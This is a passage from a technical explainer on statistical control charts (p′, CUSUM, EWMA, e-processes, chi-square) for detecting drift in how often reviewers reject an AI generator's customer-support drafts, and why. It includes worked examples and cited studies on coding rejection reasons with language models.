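3. Average these differences over the baseline. Suppose the average is 5.3.
4. Divide by 1.128, the average difference between two independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. This gives σz = 5.3 ÷ 1.128 = 4.7.
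5. Multiply the distance to the limits by σz:

**limits = p ± 3σz√(p(1 − p)/n)**

The new limits are 5% ± 1.5 points, or 3.5% and 6.5%. If the binomial assumption holds, σz is close to one and the chart is almost the same as a p-chart. The method uses differences between neighbouring days because a slow trend during the baseline hardly affects them and so barely widens the limits.

The correction can be large. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of emergency attendances at English hospitals, about 280,000 a week. Staff failed to see 4.7% of patients within four hours, close to the rejection rate in the support example. The ordinary limits are about 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Laney's method gives σz = 10.6 and limits of about 3.4% and 6.0%, which contain all 20 weeks.

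A few extreme days can inflate the differences used in Laney's chart and push its limits too far out. To prevent this, Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, discard any difference more than about 3.27 times the average before calculating the limits. Their chart, which also handles days with different numbers of reviews, gave the same limits as Laney's in simulated data. They warn that limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. Even with 30 days of perfectly binomial data, σz has a standard error of about 17%, so a team with 400 reviews a day and a σz of 0.9 or 1.1 may do better to keep the ordinary p-chart.

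Wider limits also hide the causes of the variation. If rejections jump every Monday because a weekend batch of documents loads late, Laney's method treats the jumps as normal. The company should look for such causes first, and separate charts by request type can then remove some of the remaining variation. The variation that is left limits how much extra reviews help. With 40,000 reviews a day and Laney's limits, the company detects a rise to 6% in about 7 days. Unlimited reviews would cut that only to about 6 days, because the half-point variation between days would remain.

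### Fixed and moving baselines

The limits described so far stay fixed after the baseline period. A team could instead recalculate them every day from the previous 30 days of data. This *moving baseline* adjusts automatically when customers start asking about a new product or the company switches to a better model. With a fixed baseline, a harmless lasting change can cause alarms until somebody resets the limits.

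A moving baseline also adjusts to deterioration, which makes gradual drift harder to detect. Suppose the rejection rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, reaching 7% after 100 days. The average of the previous 30 days is then 6.7%, so the moving upper limit is 10.4% and the chance of a signal that day is 0.6%. With the original fixed limit of 8.3%, the chance is 14%. A moving baseline can miss a sudden rise too. The fixed chart takes 37 days on average to detect a jump to 6%, and by then a 30-day moving baseline would contain only days at the new rate.

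Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) found the same trade-off in simulations of interacting AI agents. Fixed limits flagged legitimate learning, while moving limits could miss an agent that turned harmful slowly. Fixed limits are the safer default for an alarm meant to catch slow decline, provided someone reviews them.

### When to recalculate

NIST advises against changing the limits often, because the chart is useful only as a comparison with the past. It gives three examples of good reasons to recalculate: at least 30 more points with no known change to the process, a major process change, or a known, preventable event that alters how the process behaves. For the support team, a new model, a new definition of rejection or revised reviewer guidelines would usually qualify. A run of unexplained alarms would not justify recalculating, although Zwetsloot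 and colleagues suggest that more frequent false alarms could be a reason to check whether the baseline still fits.

When the team installs a new model, it should keep the old limits until it has about 25 days of data from the new one. During that time the chart shows whether reviewers reject the new model's drafts more often than the old one's. If they do, the team has to decide whether the higher rate is acceptable before making it the new centre line.

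Each new centre line should be compared with the original one as well as the previous one. The difference between two 30-day baselines has a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points, so a rise of 0.3 points from one to the next could easily be chance. Four such rises in a row would take the centre line from 5% to 6.2% without any single update looking unusual.

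## Catching small and slow rises

A p-chart checks each day against its limits without using earlier days. Suppose reviewers reject 27 of 400 drafts on each of five successive days. No day reaches the 34 rejections that trigger a signal, but a stable generator would have 27 or more rejections on all five days only about once in 500,000 five-day periods. Each day is 1.6 standard deviations above average, while the total of 135 rejections in 2,000 reviews is 3.6 standard deviations above. The total stands out more because the excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

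The team doesn't know when the change began, so it can't just pool the days since then. A seven-day average dilutes a rise that started yesterday and leaves out evidence more than a week old. The methods below deal with the unknown starting day in different ways.

### The CUSUM

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, weighs two hypotheses: that the rejection rate is still p₀ = 5%, or that it has risen to p₁ = 7%. A rejection is 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. An acceptance is 0.93/0.95 = 0.979 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over many drafts gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record favours 7% over 5%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a rejection adds ln 1.4 = 0.3365 and an acceptance subtracts 0.0213. A day with R rejections among 400 drafts contributes

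0.3365R − 0.0213(400 − R) = 0.3578R − 8.51

Dividing by 0.3578 puts the score in units of rejections and leaves R − 23.8. The chart adds this up from day to day but never lets the total fall below zero:

**Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Rₜ − 23.8), starting from C₀ = 0**

On a day with a different number of reviews, the team subtracts 5.95% of that number instead of 23.8. The score falls by 3.8 on an average stable day and rises by 4.2 on an average day at 7%. The floor at zero prevents a long stretch with few rejections from hiding a later rise in rejections. It also means the team doesn't need to know which day the rise began, because the score always equals the total counted from whichever starting day gives the strongest evidence of a rise.

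Here is the chart over eight days, with a signal at 12.8.

| Day | Rejections | Rejections − 23.8 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 18 | −5.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 24 | +0.2 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 30 | +6.2 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 25 | +1.2 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 29 | +5.2 | 16.0 (signal) |

The p-chart would not have raised an alarm on any of these days. The CUSUM was last at zero on day 3, which also suggests that the trouble began around day 4. The team should look first at what changed around then, though chance can shift this date by several days.

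E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, recounts that in 1986 George Moustakides proved it optimal for detecting a one-sided change. If the rise is exactly the size the designer chose, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms. The p-chart's upper limit is a CUSUM with an extreme setting, which subtracts 33 each day and signals as soon as the score is above zero. That setting suits a jump to about 12.5%, so the p-chart is slow to detect small rises.

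Machine-learning software often includes a "Page–Hinkley test". Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, show that it is mathematically the same chart, but with a different baseline. Quality engineers take the baseline from a separate stable period, while drift-detection software mostly uses the average of all observations so far, including the current one. A team that uses such software should check which baseline it uses, because a running average has the same weakness as a moving baseline.

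### Setting the threshold

No simple formula gives the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, so the usual method is simulation:

1. Generate a long series of stable days, each with 400 drafts and a 5% chance of rejection per draft.
2. Run the CUSUM with a trial threshold and record how many days pass before it signals.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and average the results to get the average run length.
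4. Raise the threshold if false alarms come too often, lower it if they are rarer than necessary, and try again.

A threshold of 12.8 gives a false alarm about every 480 days, the same as the p-chart's upper limit. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 reduces false alarms from about one every 175 days to about one every 1,070, while the average time to detect a rise to 7% increases only from 3.1 days to 4.3. The team can therefore make false alarms much rarer by accepting about one extra day of delay.

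Step 1 assumes that drafts are independent and that the underlying rate is constant. If the rate ordinarily varies from day to day with a standard deviation of half a point, the threshold of 12.8 gives a false alarm about every 250 days instead of every 480. The simulation can include this variation by drawing whole days at random from the baseline record instead of generating artificial ones. But drawing single days breaks up runs of bad days, so a team that sees such runs in its baseline should draw whole weeks.

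After an alarm and a repair, the team can restart the score at half the threshold instead of at zero. If the repair has failed and the rate is still 7%, this *head start* reduces the average time to notice from 3.8 days to about 2.5. It shortens the average wait for a false alarm by only about 4%. According to Saccucci and colleagues, the chemical company DuPont nearly always used this setting in a system that ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs daily.

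### The EWMA

The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives recent days more weight and lets older ones fade. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959 as the "geometric moving average", according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. If rₜ is the rejection rate on day t, then

**zₜ = λrₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = p₀**

With λ = 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The five most recent days together have about two-thirds of the weight. The chart signals a rise when zₜ exceeds

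**p₀ + L √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n × λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )**

The term in square brackets approaches one within a couple of weeks, after which the limit is constant. With λ = 0.2, the factor λ/(2 − λ) is 1/9, so the average has a third of the daily rate's standard deviation, 0.36 points instead of 1.09. Setting L = 2.8 puts the limit at 6.02% and gives a false alarm about every 480 days. For the eight days in the table, the EWMA reaches 5.99% on day 7 and 6.24% on day 8, so it signals on day 8, the same day as the CUSUM.

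Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) apply this chart to a classifier's stream of right and wrong predictions in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*. They note that a λ between 0.1 and 0.3 is usually recommended, and they found that 0.2 works well across a range of changes. A high λ makes the chart respond quickly to changes but also to noise, while a low λ delays detection (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026). Ross and colleagues set L by a simulated search, which they run once before monitoring starts.

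The EWMA is preferable when people will read the chart as well as wait for its alarms. It shows the rejection rate as a percentage that a manager can interpret, whereas a CUSUM of 9.6 means little to anyone who didn't design it. Adding a lower limit to the same chart lets it detect falls too, while a CUSUM needs a second score for that. The EWMA's weakness is inertia, because earlier low values can delay an alarm. If a lucky week has pulled the average down to 4.3% when the generator gets worse, the chart takes over a day longer to detect a rise to 7%. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't go below zero.

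Both charts require the team to choose what size of rise to look for, by setting p₁ or λ. If the team has no idea how large a rise to expect, it can use a *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) chart, which estimates the size from recent data and tests for a rise of that size. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011) studies such charts for detecting a wide range of increases in a defect rate. GLR charts take more computing, and two CUSUMs with different settings would probably work nearly as well for a support team, if the team sets their thresholds jointly.

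### When rejections are rare

Suppose the team wants a separate alarm for drafts that reveal another customer's data, which reviewers find in one draft per 1,000. With 400 reviews a day, most days have none. The p-chart formula gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or 2.3 drafts a day, so the chart signals only when a day has three or more. It doesn't signal on days with one or two, even if several such days come close together.

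The alternative, which Thomas Calvin proposed in 1983, is to chart the number of acceptances between rejections. At a rate of 0.1% the average gap is 999 acceptances, and shorter gaps suggest that the rate has risen. One short gap is weak evidence, though. At the 0.1% rate, the next rejection comes within five reviews 0.5% of the time, and if the rate quadruples, that figure rises to only 2%.

Patrick Bourke's 1991 version accumulates the gaps between rejections in a CUSUM. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, the rule derived from the likelihood ratio is to add 462 to the score at each rejection, subtract the number of reviews since the previous rejection, and reset the score to zero if the result is negative. The chart signals at 869, which it reaches if two more rejections arrive within 55 reviews of the first, or three more within 517. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood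 Based CUSUM*, by Mousavi and Reynolds, includes an equivalent design that gives a false alarm every 50,760 reviews, or 127 days at the team's pace. With the same false-alarm rate for both charts, the CUSUM takes about 16 days to detect a doubling of the rejection rate and the p-chart takes 21. If the rejection rate quadruples, they take about 3.5 and 4.6 days.

Some researchers concluded that a CUSUM of gaps is more sensitive than one that updates after every review. Saccucci and colleagues explain that the two are equivalent and signal at the same draft if their starting values match. The CUSUM of gaps appeared more sensitive because it had a hidden head start and the other chart had none.

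Clustering is a more serious problem for rare events. One badly written help page could produce several leaks in a row. In Mousavi and Reynolds's calculations, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring reviews cuts the interval between false alarms from 50,760 reviews to 24,649. Reviewing a random tenth of the drafts reduces this correlation, because it usually separates related drafts. A team that doesn't sample this way can count several leaks from one source as a single event.

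### Betting against stability

The thresholds so far control how often false alarms occur, but even a stable process will eventually trigger one. An *e-process* can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains it as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

The team starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every review. A rejection multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.93/0.95 (about 0.979). When the rejection rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.93/0.95 = 0.07 + 0.93 = 1, so the bet is fair. The team raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 can't have more than 1 on average when they stop, so wealth can reach 100 in at most 1% of cases. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the game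 lasts, so the team can check after every review and still have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in total.

The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM. If the rejection rate is really 7%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.07 × 0.3365 − 0.93 × 0.0213 = 0.00377 per review. Wealth reaches 100 when its logarithm reaches ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 1,220 reviews, or three days.

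That figure assumes the rise begins on the first day of betting. During a stable period, average wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky sequences produce very large gains, while the typical sequence loses. The logarithm of wealth falls by 1.36 on an average stable day, which cuts wealth to about a quarter of its previous value. After 30 stable days, typical wealth is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. At 7%, the logarithm rises by 1.51 a day, so the bettor needs 27 days to get back to 1 and three more to reach 100. Every stable day before the change therefore adds about 0.9 days to the delay.

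*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the software library GLIDE, describes a similar problem in a simulated AI assistant. GLIDE's monitor combines an automated judge's labels on 100 conversations a week with human labels on 20 of them. It signals when there is enough evidence that the average hallucination rate since launch exceeds 30%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks it.

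In a 50-week run with a steady rate of 28%, separate weekly tests gave four false alarms and the monitor gave none. In another run, the rate began to climb gradually after 15 stable weeks. The monitor signalled in week 38, about 20 weeks after the rate had passed 30%. By then the rate was near 55%. The signal came late because the low rates in the early weeks had held the average down. The setting was also lenient, allowing a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter one would have taken longer.

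### Restarting the bets

Starting a new bet every day avoids having to recover old losses, but each bet adds another chance of a false alarm. Farran keeps the lifetime guarantee by splitting the initial stake among the bets. The bet that starts on day t gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), and the shares for all days add up to one. Later bets start with less, so they have to grow more. A bet that starts on day 101 needs to multiply its stake by about a million to bring the total to 100, which takes about ten days at a 7% rejection rate. After 1,000 stable days, it takes about 13.

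Better design can't remove this growth in delay. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that for any detector with a fixed lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time elapsed. This holds even if the detector is given the exact rates before and after the change.

*E-detectors* give up the lifetime guarantee to avoid this. In the version that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, recommend when the team can't calculate an exact threshold, the bettor stakes a new unit every day and adds up the wealth from all the bets. If Lₜ is the day's likelihood ratio, the total is

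**Mₜ = Lₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0**

In a stable process each bet is worth 1 on average, so the average total equals the number of days. If the chart signals when the total reaches 100, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days. It is usually longer, because the total tends to jump well past the threshold. In the support example, a threshold of 100 gives a false alarm about every 280 days, and 175 gives one about every 480. The delay no longer depends on how long the stable period lasted.

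This guarantee holds even when the rejection rate varies from draft to draft or depends on earlier drafts, as long as the chance of rejection, given everything so far, never exceeds p₀. Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose form varied with injuries and line-ups. Their detector used only a generous bound on the points difference in each game, with no model of how scores vary, and signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

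The condition on p₀ is strict, however. If a team bets against 5% when the true stable rate is 5.2%, its expected wealth grows even without drift, and neither guarantee holds. The team can set p₀ slightly above the baseline estimate, but this slows detection. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), whose method monitors a language model as it writes, acknowledges that it has this weakness, because an average from healthy runs doesn't establish that the condition holds at every step. It also notes that adding a CUSUM's floor takes the method further from a true e-process. With such a floor, a team tops its wealth back up to 1 after every loss, so it can't claim a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm.

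### How the methods compare

The table gives approximate average delays, in days, for 400 reviews a day. Each chart is at its starting value when the rise begins, except in the last row, where the rise follows 100 stable days.

| Method | False alarms | Rise to 6% | Rise to 7% | Rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart, signal at 34 rejections | every 480 days | 37 | 7 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM designed for 7% | every 480 days | 13 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
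| CUSUM designed for 6% (subtract 21.9, signal at 22) | every 480 days | 11 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | every 480 days | 10 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| E-detector, signal at 175 | every 480 days | 13 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| E-process with split stake | at most 1% chance ever | 65 | 10 | 3 |

Any of the four cumulative charts with the same false-alarm rate would serve the support team well, and the small differences among them matter less than their gap from the p-chart. The p-chart detects a rise to 10% slightly faster, so it makes sense to keep it for sudden failures and add a CUSUM or EWMA. Two charts produce more false alarms than one, so the team should raise both thresholds a little to compensate.

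The lifetime guarantee makes small and slow rises harder to catch. It is worth having when a false alarm would be very disruptive, such as when a signal automatically withdraws the generator from service. It also needs no simulation, while the calculated thresholds of other charts can be hard to get right. In tests on an automated reviewer, Li found that an e-process detected a subtle change that a calibrated Page–Hinkley test missed.

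Cumulative charts have less of an advantage when drift is gradual. If the rejection rate climbs from 5% by 0.02 percentage points a day, the p-chart takes about eight weeks on average to signal, and the CUSUM about six. For most of that time, the rise is too small for any method to distinguish from chance with 400 reviews a day.

A chart sensitive enough to detect small rises will also give more false alarms if its baseline is set slightly too low. If the true stable rate is 5.2% and the team set its charts for 5%, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 180 days, compared with about every 260 for the p-chart's upper limit. A team that uses a CUSUM should therefore collect baseline data for longer than it would for a p-chart.

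## Charting the reasons for rejection

A generator can get worse while the total number of rejections stays the same. Suppose the support team sorts rejections into four reasons: factual error, wrong tone, misstated company policy and incomplete answer. In a normal week, reviewers read 2,800 drafts and reject 140. In a later week they again reject 140 of 2,800, but the mix of reasons has changed, which a chart of the total rejection rate doesn't show.

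| Reason | Normal week (E) | New week (O) | Difference | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 56 | 84 | +28 | 14.00 |
| Tone | 42 | 21 | −21 | 10.50 |
| Policy | 28 | 21 | −7 | 1.75 |
| Incomplete | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 0 | 26.25 |

The last column adds up to the *chi-square statistic*:

**χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E**

We divide by E because the counts for common reasons vary more by chance. With the total fixed, three of the four counts determine the fourth, so the statistic has three *degrees of freedom*, and it averages about 3 in a stable process. A limit of 11.3 gives a false alarm about once in 100 stable weeks. Chance alone would produce a value of 26.25 or more about once in 120,000 weeks.

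The statistic flags only a change in the mix of reasons. If the count for every reason doubled, the expected counts for 280 rejections would double too and the statistic would be zero, so the team still needs its chart of the total. The statistic also doesn't show which reasons rose and which fell. A week with 28 factual, 63 tone, 35 policy and 14 incomplete rejections also scores 26.25.

*Monitoring multinomial processes based on a weighted chi-square control chart* (Achouri, Khedhiri and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a chi-square chart signals for a sample with no defective items. It proposes giving more weight to increases in the worst categories. In one simulated improvement, the ordinary chart signalled after about one sample on average and the weighted chart after 137. But the paper contradicts itself on whether the weights also speed up the detection of deterioration.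 The weights also require categories ordered from best to worst, and the support team's reasons have no such order. It is simpler to check the table to see which reasons rose.

The calculation treats the normal week's counts as exact, so they should come from a long baseline. If the baseline were only one week, chance would affect both weeks' counts, and the correct statistic would be 13.6 instead of 26.25. With eight baseline weeks showing the same mix, it would be 23.3.

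Like the daily rate, the mix of reasons may vary more than the formula allows. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), which applies a related chart to Salmonella reports in Germany, warns that such extra variation is usual for proportions. The team can check for it by calculating the statistic for each baseline week. If the average is 6 instead of 3, halving every value is a rough correction. The new week would then score 13.1, still above the limit.

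### Shares and rates

Now suppose that factual errors double and nothing else changes.

| Reason | Count | Share of rejections | Rate per reviewed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 56 → 112 | 40% → 57% | 2% → 4% |
| Tone | 42 → 42 | 30% → 21% | 1.5% → 1.5% |
| Policy | 28 → 28 | 20% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Incomplete | 14 → 14 | 10% → 7% | 0.5% → 0.5% |

Shares add up to 100%, so when one reason's share rises, at least one other has to fall. A smaller share for tone therefore doesn't show that the generator's tone has improved. The chi-square statistic has the same weakness because it also compares shares. It is 24 for this week, and 9.6 of that comes from the three reasons that didn't change.

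Chance variation can also make one reason's share fall when another's rises. *Control Charts for Time-Dependent Categorical Processes* (Weiß, 2017) gives the formula for how counts in different categories vary together. Among a fixed number of rejections, the factual and tone counts have a correlation of −0.53 even when nothing is wrong, compared with −0.02 among a fixed number of reviewed drafts. The team should therefore chart each reason as a rate per reviewed draft and use shares only to describe the mix.

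Published figures use different denominators. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a hospital warning about blood pressure, clinicians gave "other" as their override reason 81 times, which is 6.5% of the 1,243 alerts but 10.9% of the 742 overrides. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, allows several labels per failed run and reports each category as a share of all labels. On a monitoring chart, that method would make the remaining reasons appear to decline whenever the coder began to use one label more freely.

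Rates can still mislead when each rejection is counted under only its primary reason. If the coding rules put factual errors before tone, a rude draft with the wrong refund amount counts as a factual error. Suppose half of the 42 drafts with a bad tone also had factual errors. The tone count would drop to 21, although the drafts would be just as rude. Charting secondary faults as well would show that tone had not improved.

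### A separate chart for each reason

If each of the four charts has a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, about 4% of stable weeks will have at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 1% by the number of charts, leaving 0.25% for each. The binomial distribution then gives these limits for a rise.

| Reason | Normal week | Signal at | New week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 56 | 79 | 84 (signal) |
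| Tone | 42 | 62 | 21 |
| Policy | 28 | 45 | 21 |
| Incomplete | 14 | 27 | 14 |

Unlike the chi-square chart, these charts show which reason has risen. They can also be more sensitive than the chart of the total rejection rate, because random variation in the other reasons can obscure a rise in the total. If factual errors rise from 2% to 3% of drafts and the other three reasons stay the same, the total rises from 5% to 6%. The factual chart then has about a 72% chance of signalling each week, compared with 30% for a weekly chart of the total with the same false-alarm rate.

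The total is better at detecting a small rise in every reason at once, so it makes sense to chart it alongside the individual reasons. It then counts as a fifth chart in the correction. The number of charts should stay small, because each one raises the limits on all the others. A team with twenty reasons would have to allow each chart only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per week.

### Multinomial CUSUM charts

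A CUSUM can also combine all the reasons into one score. Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *Methods for monitoring multiple proportions when inspecting continuously*, proposed such a chart, the *multinomial CUSUM*. The team specifies the normal probability p₀ of each outcome, acceptance included, and the probability p₁ under the failure it fears. Each reviewed draft then changes the score according to its outcome:

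**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁/p₀)), starting from S₀ = 0**

For example, a broken document search might raise factual errors from 2% to 3% and policy errors from 1% to 2%, without affecting tone or completeness. Acceptances would fall from 95% to 93%. A factual rejection then adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the score, and a policy rejection adds more, ln 2 = 0.693, because this fault would double policy errors. An acceptance subtracts 0.021, and the other two reasons leave the score unchanged. With 400 reviews a day, and ignoring the floor at zero, the score falls by an average of 2.1 on a stable day and rises by an average of 2.5 on a day with the broken search.

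The chart works well if the team has guessed the failure correctly. In *GLR Charts for Monitoring Multiple Proportions*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2012) simulated a process in which items are normally 65% good, 25% fair and 10% bad. They designed the CUSUMs for a shift to about 45%, 30% and 25%, and set every chart to give a false alarm about every 280 items. The table shows the average number of items before a signal.

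| Actual shift (good, fair, bad) | Multinomial CUSUM | Separate CUSUM per category | GLR chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 30%, 25% (as planned) | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% (unplanned) | 299 | 38 | 40 |

When the proportions shifted in an unplanned direction, the multinomial CUSUM took longer to signal than it would have with no change. The GLR chart, which estimates the new proportions from the data, did well for both planned and unplanned shifts. When 99.4% of items were normally good, it outperformed the CUSUMs for nearly every shift, even in the planned direction. Lee and colleagues didn't test a process with 5% rejections.

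A support team seldom knows in advance which fault is coming, so a separate CUSUM for each reason is the better default. A multinomial CUSUM is worth adding to detect a specific fault that has happened before. With either approach, related drafts can make false alarms more frequent. In a process with 94% good items and two kinds of defect, Weiß found that a correlation of 0.25 between neighbouring items cut the interval between false alarms from 502 items to 246. Random sampling reduces this problem when charting reasons, as it does when charting the total.

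### Rare reasons and "other"

The chi-square limit is unreliable when some expected counts are very small. A common rule of thumb is that each category should have an expected count of at least five. With four reasons, 20 rejections a day are too few to meet this rule, but 140 a week are enough. Suppose the team adds a reason that normally occurs once every five weeks, so its expected weekly count is 0.2. Two cases in one week would add (2 − 0.2)²/0.2 = 16.2 to the statistic. The 1% limit for five reasons is 13.3, so those two cases alone would trigger a signal. Two or more cases occur by chance in 1.75% of stable weeks, so this one reason would cause more false alarms than the 1% the team intended for the whole chart.

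The team can merge rare reasons before calculating the statistic, or set the limit by simulation. A serious reason, such as a leak of private data, should have its own chart even if it is rare.

An increase in "other" rejections may indicate a new kind of failure. Suppose reviewers normally use "other" four times a week, and after an update the generator starts recommending a mobile app that the company doesn't have. If "other" rises to 12, total rejections rise by only eight, which is well within their normal range. But a stable process would produce 12 or more "other" rejections about once in 1,100 weeks.

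A rise in "other" could plausibly indicate a new kind of failure, but there seems to be no published test of this. "Other" can also rise because reviewers are in a hurry or because nobody has explained a new code to them. It can stay flat during a new failure if reviewers force the new cases into old categories. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a language model assigned reasons to failed runs by AI agents and could write in its own reason, but it did so in fewer than 0.5% of runs. Its instructions told it to include any listed category that matched even partially, which leaves few cases for "other".

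### What comments can reveal

The hospital-alert study by Aaron and colleagues, in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, gives some evidence of how useful reviewers' comments are. At the Partners HealthCare hospitals, 282 rules triggered at least one alert over nearly two years, and 120 of those rules drew at least ten comments from clinicians who overrode the alerts. A researcher read up to 50 comments per rule, for a total of 4,868 out of 36,369, and checked complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the classifications.

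They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but overlooked important information in a patient's record. These 75 malfunctioning rules were 27% of the 282 rules. One was supposed to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and clinicians complained that their patients' results were normal. After the repair, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

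The researchers then tested three ways to rank the 120 rules automatically. The *AUC* is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranked by | AUC | Malfunctioning rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation suggesting frustration | 0.723 | 16 |
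| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 0.738 | 17 |

Twenty rules picked at random would include 12 or 13 malfunctioning ones, so the wording of the comments was informative. The classifier needed much more preparation than the word list and did only slightly better, so the hospitals didn't adopt it. Instead, they email all comments to their alert team daily, with the frustrated ones highlighted. A support team could easily do the same with about 20 rejections a day.

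The study doesn't show that comments give early warning of drift, because it ranked rules over one fixed period and didn't follow them as they broke or recovered. The alerts also came from written rules, so investigators could check each one against its rule's stated logic, which a generative model doesn't have. The figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers found malfunctions by following up comments, and a broken rule whose comments gave no hint of trouble would have counted as working. They also built the word list from the same comments they tested it on.

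### Assigning reasons with a language model

A person can easily assign reasons to 140 rejections a week. A company that reviews 40,000 drafts a day and rejects 2,000 would probably use a language model instead. The results depend heavily on the categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models could sometimes identify broad kinds of failure but did poorly on specific ones, especially when they had to trace an error to a particular step. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compared automatically discovered problems in 117 agent runs with human labels in 12 categories. The best model had an F1 score of 0.459. F1 penalises both missed and false labels, and a perfect match scores 1.

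People disagree about reasons too. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two panels of three people labelled failed agent runs, and their agreement score was 0.66. We can't expect a model to match human labels much better than that.

For charting, correct trends matter more than a correct label on every rejection, and the evidence that automated labeling gets trends right is mixed. *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature* (2025) used a language model to classify the origins of species names. The trends over time in the model's labels closely followed those in human labels for every category except "Other". This exception matters for a team that relies on "other" to reveal new failures.

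*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports less encouraging results from testing statistical conclusions drawn from models' labels across 37 tasks. Between 31% and 50% of the conclusions were wrong, depending on the model. Those models were small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, but the risk of a wrong conclusion was above 50% even on several tasks with F1 scores over 0.93. A few mistakes are enough to reverse a comparison if they mostly go in one direction.

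It therefore seems sensible to give a model only a few broad reasons and leave "other" to people. The CDC, the US public health agency, has used a system called MedCoder to code death certificates since June 2022, and the system's machine-learning part likewise concentrates on common causes of death.

### When the coding model changes

Constant coding errors distort the level of a chart, but a change in the errors can look like drift. The normal week had 56 factual, 42 tone, 28 policy and 14 incomplete rejections. If the team switches to a new coding model that classes half of the tone rejections and a quarter of the policy rejections as factual, the counts become 84, 21, 21 and 14. These are the same as in the new week at the start of this section, and the chi-square statistic is 26.25, even though the generator hasn't changed. The total stays the same because the coding model only sorts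 drafts that reviewers have already rejected.

Different models apply the same instructions differently. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) had five models grade customer-support work on five criteria. The graders differed much more on some criteria, such as whether the agent followed the required workflow, than on others. In *Harness-IF* (2026), replacing one grading model with another changed the pass rates of individual coding agents by −40 to +33 percentage points.

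Even an upgrade within the same model family can change how severely a model grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders and found that severity changed in all five. The largest change would have looked like a fall of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, although the essays were the same. These three studies measured scores or pass marks, not reasons for rejection, but coding reasons requires the same kind of judgement.

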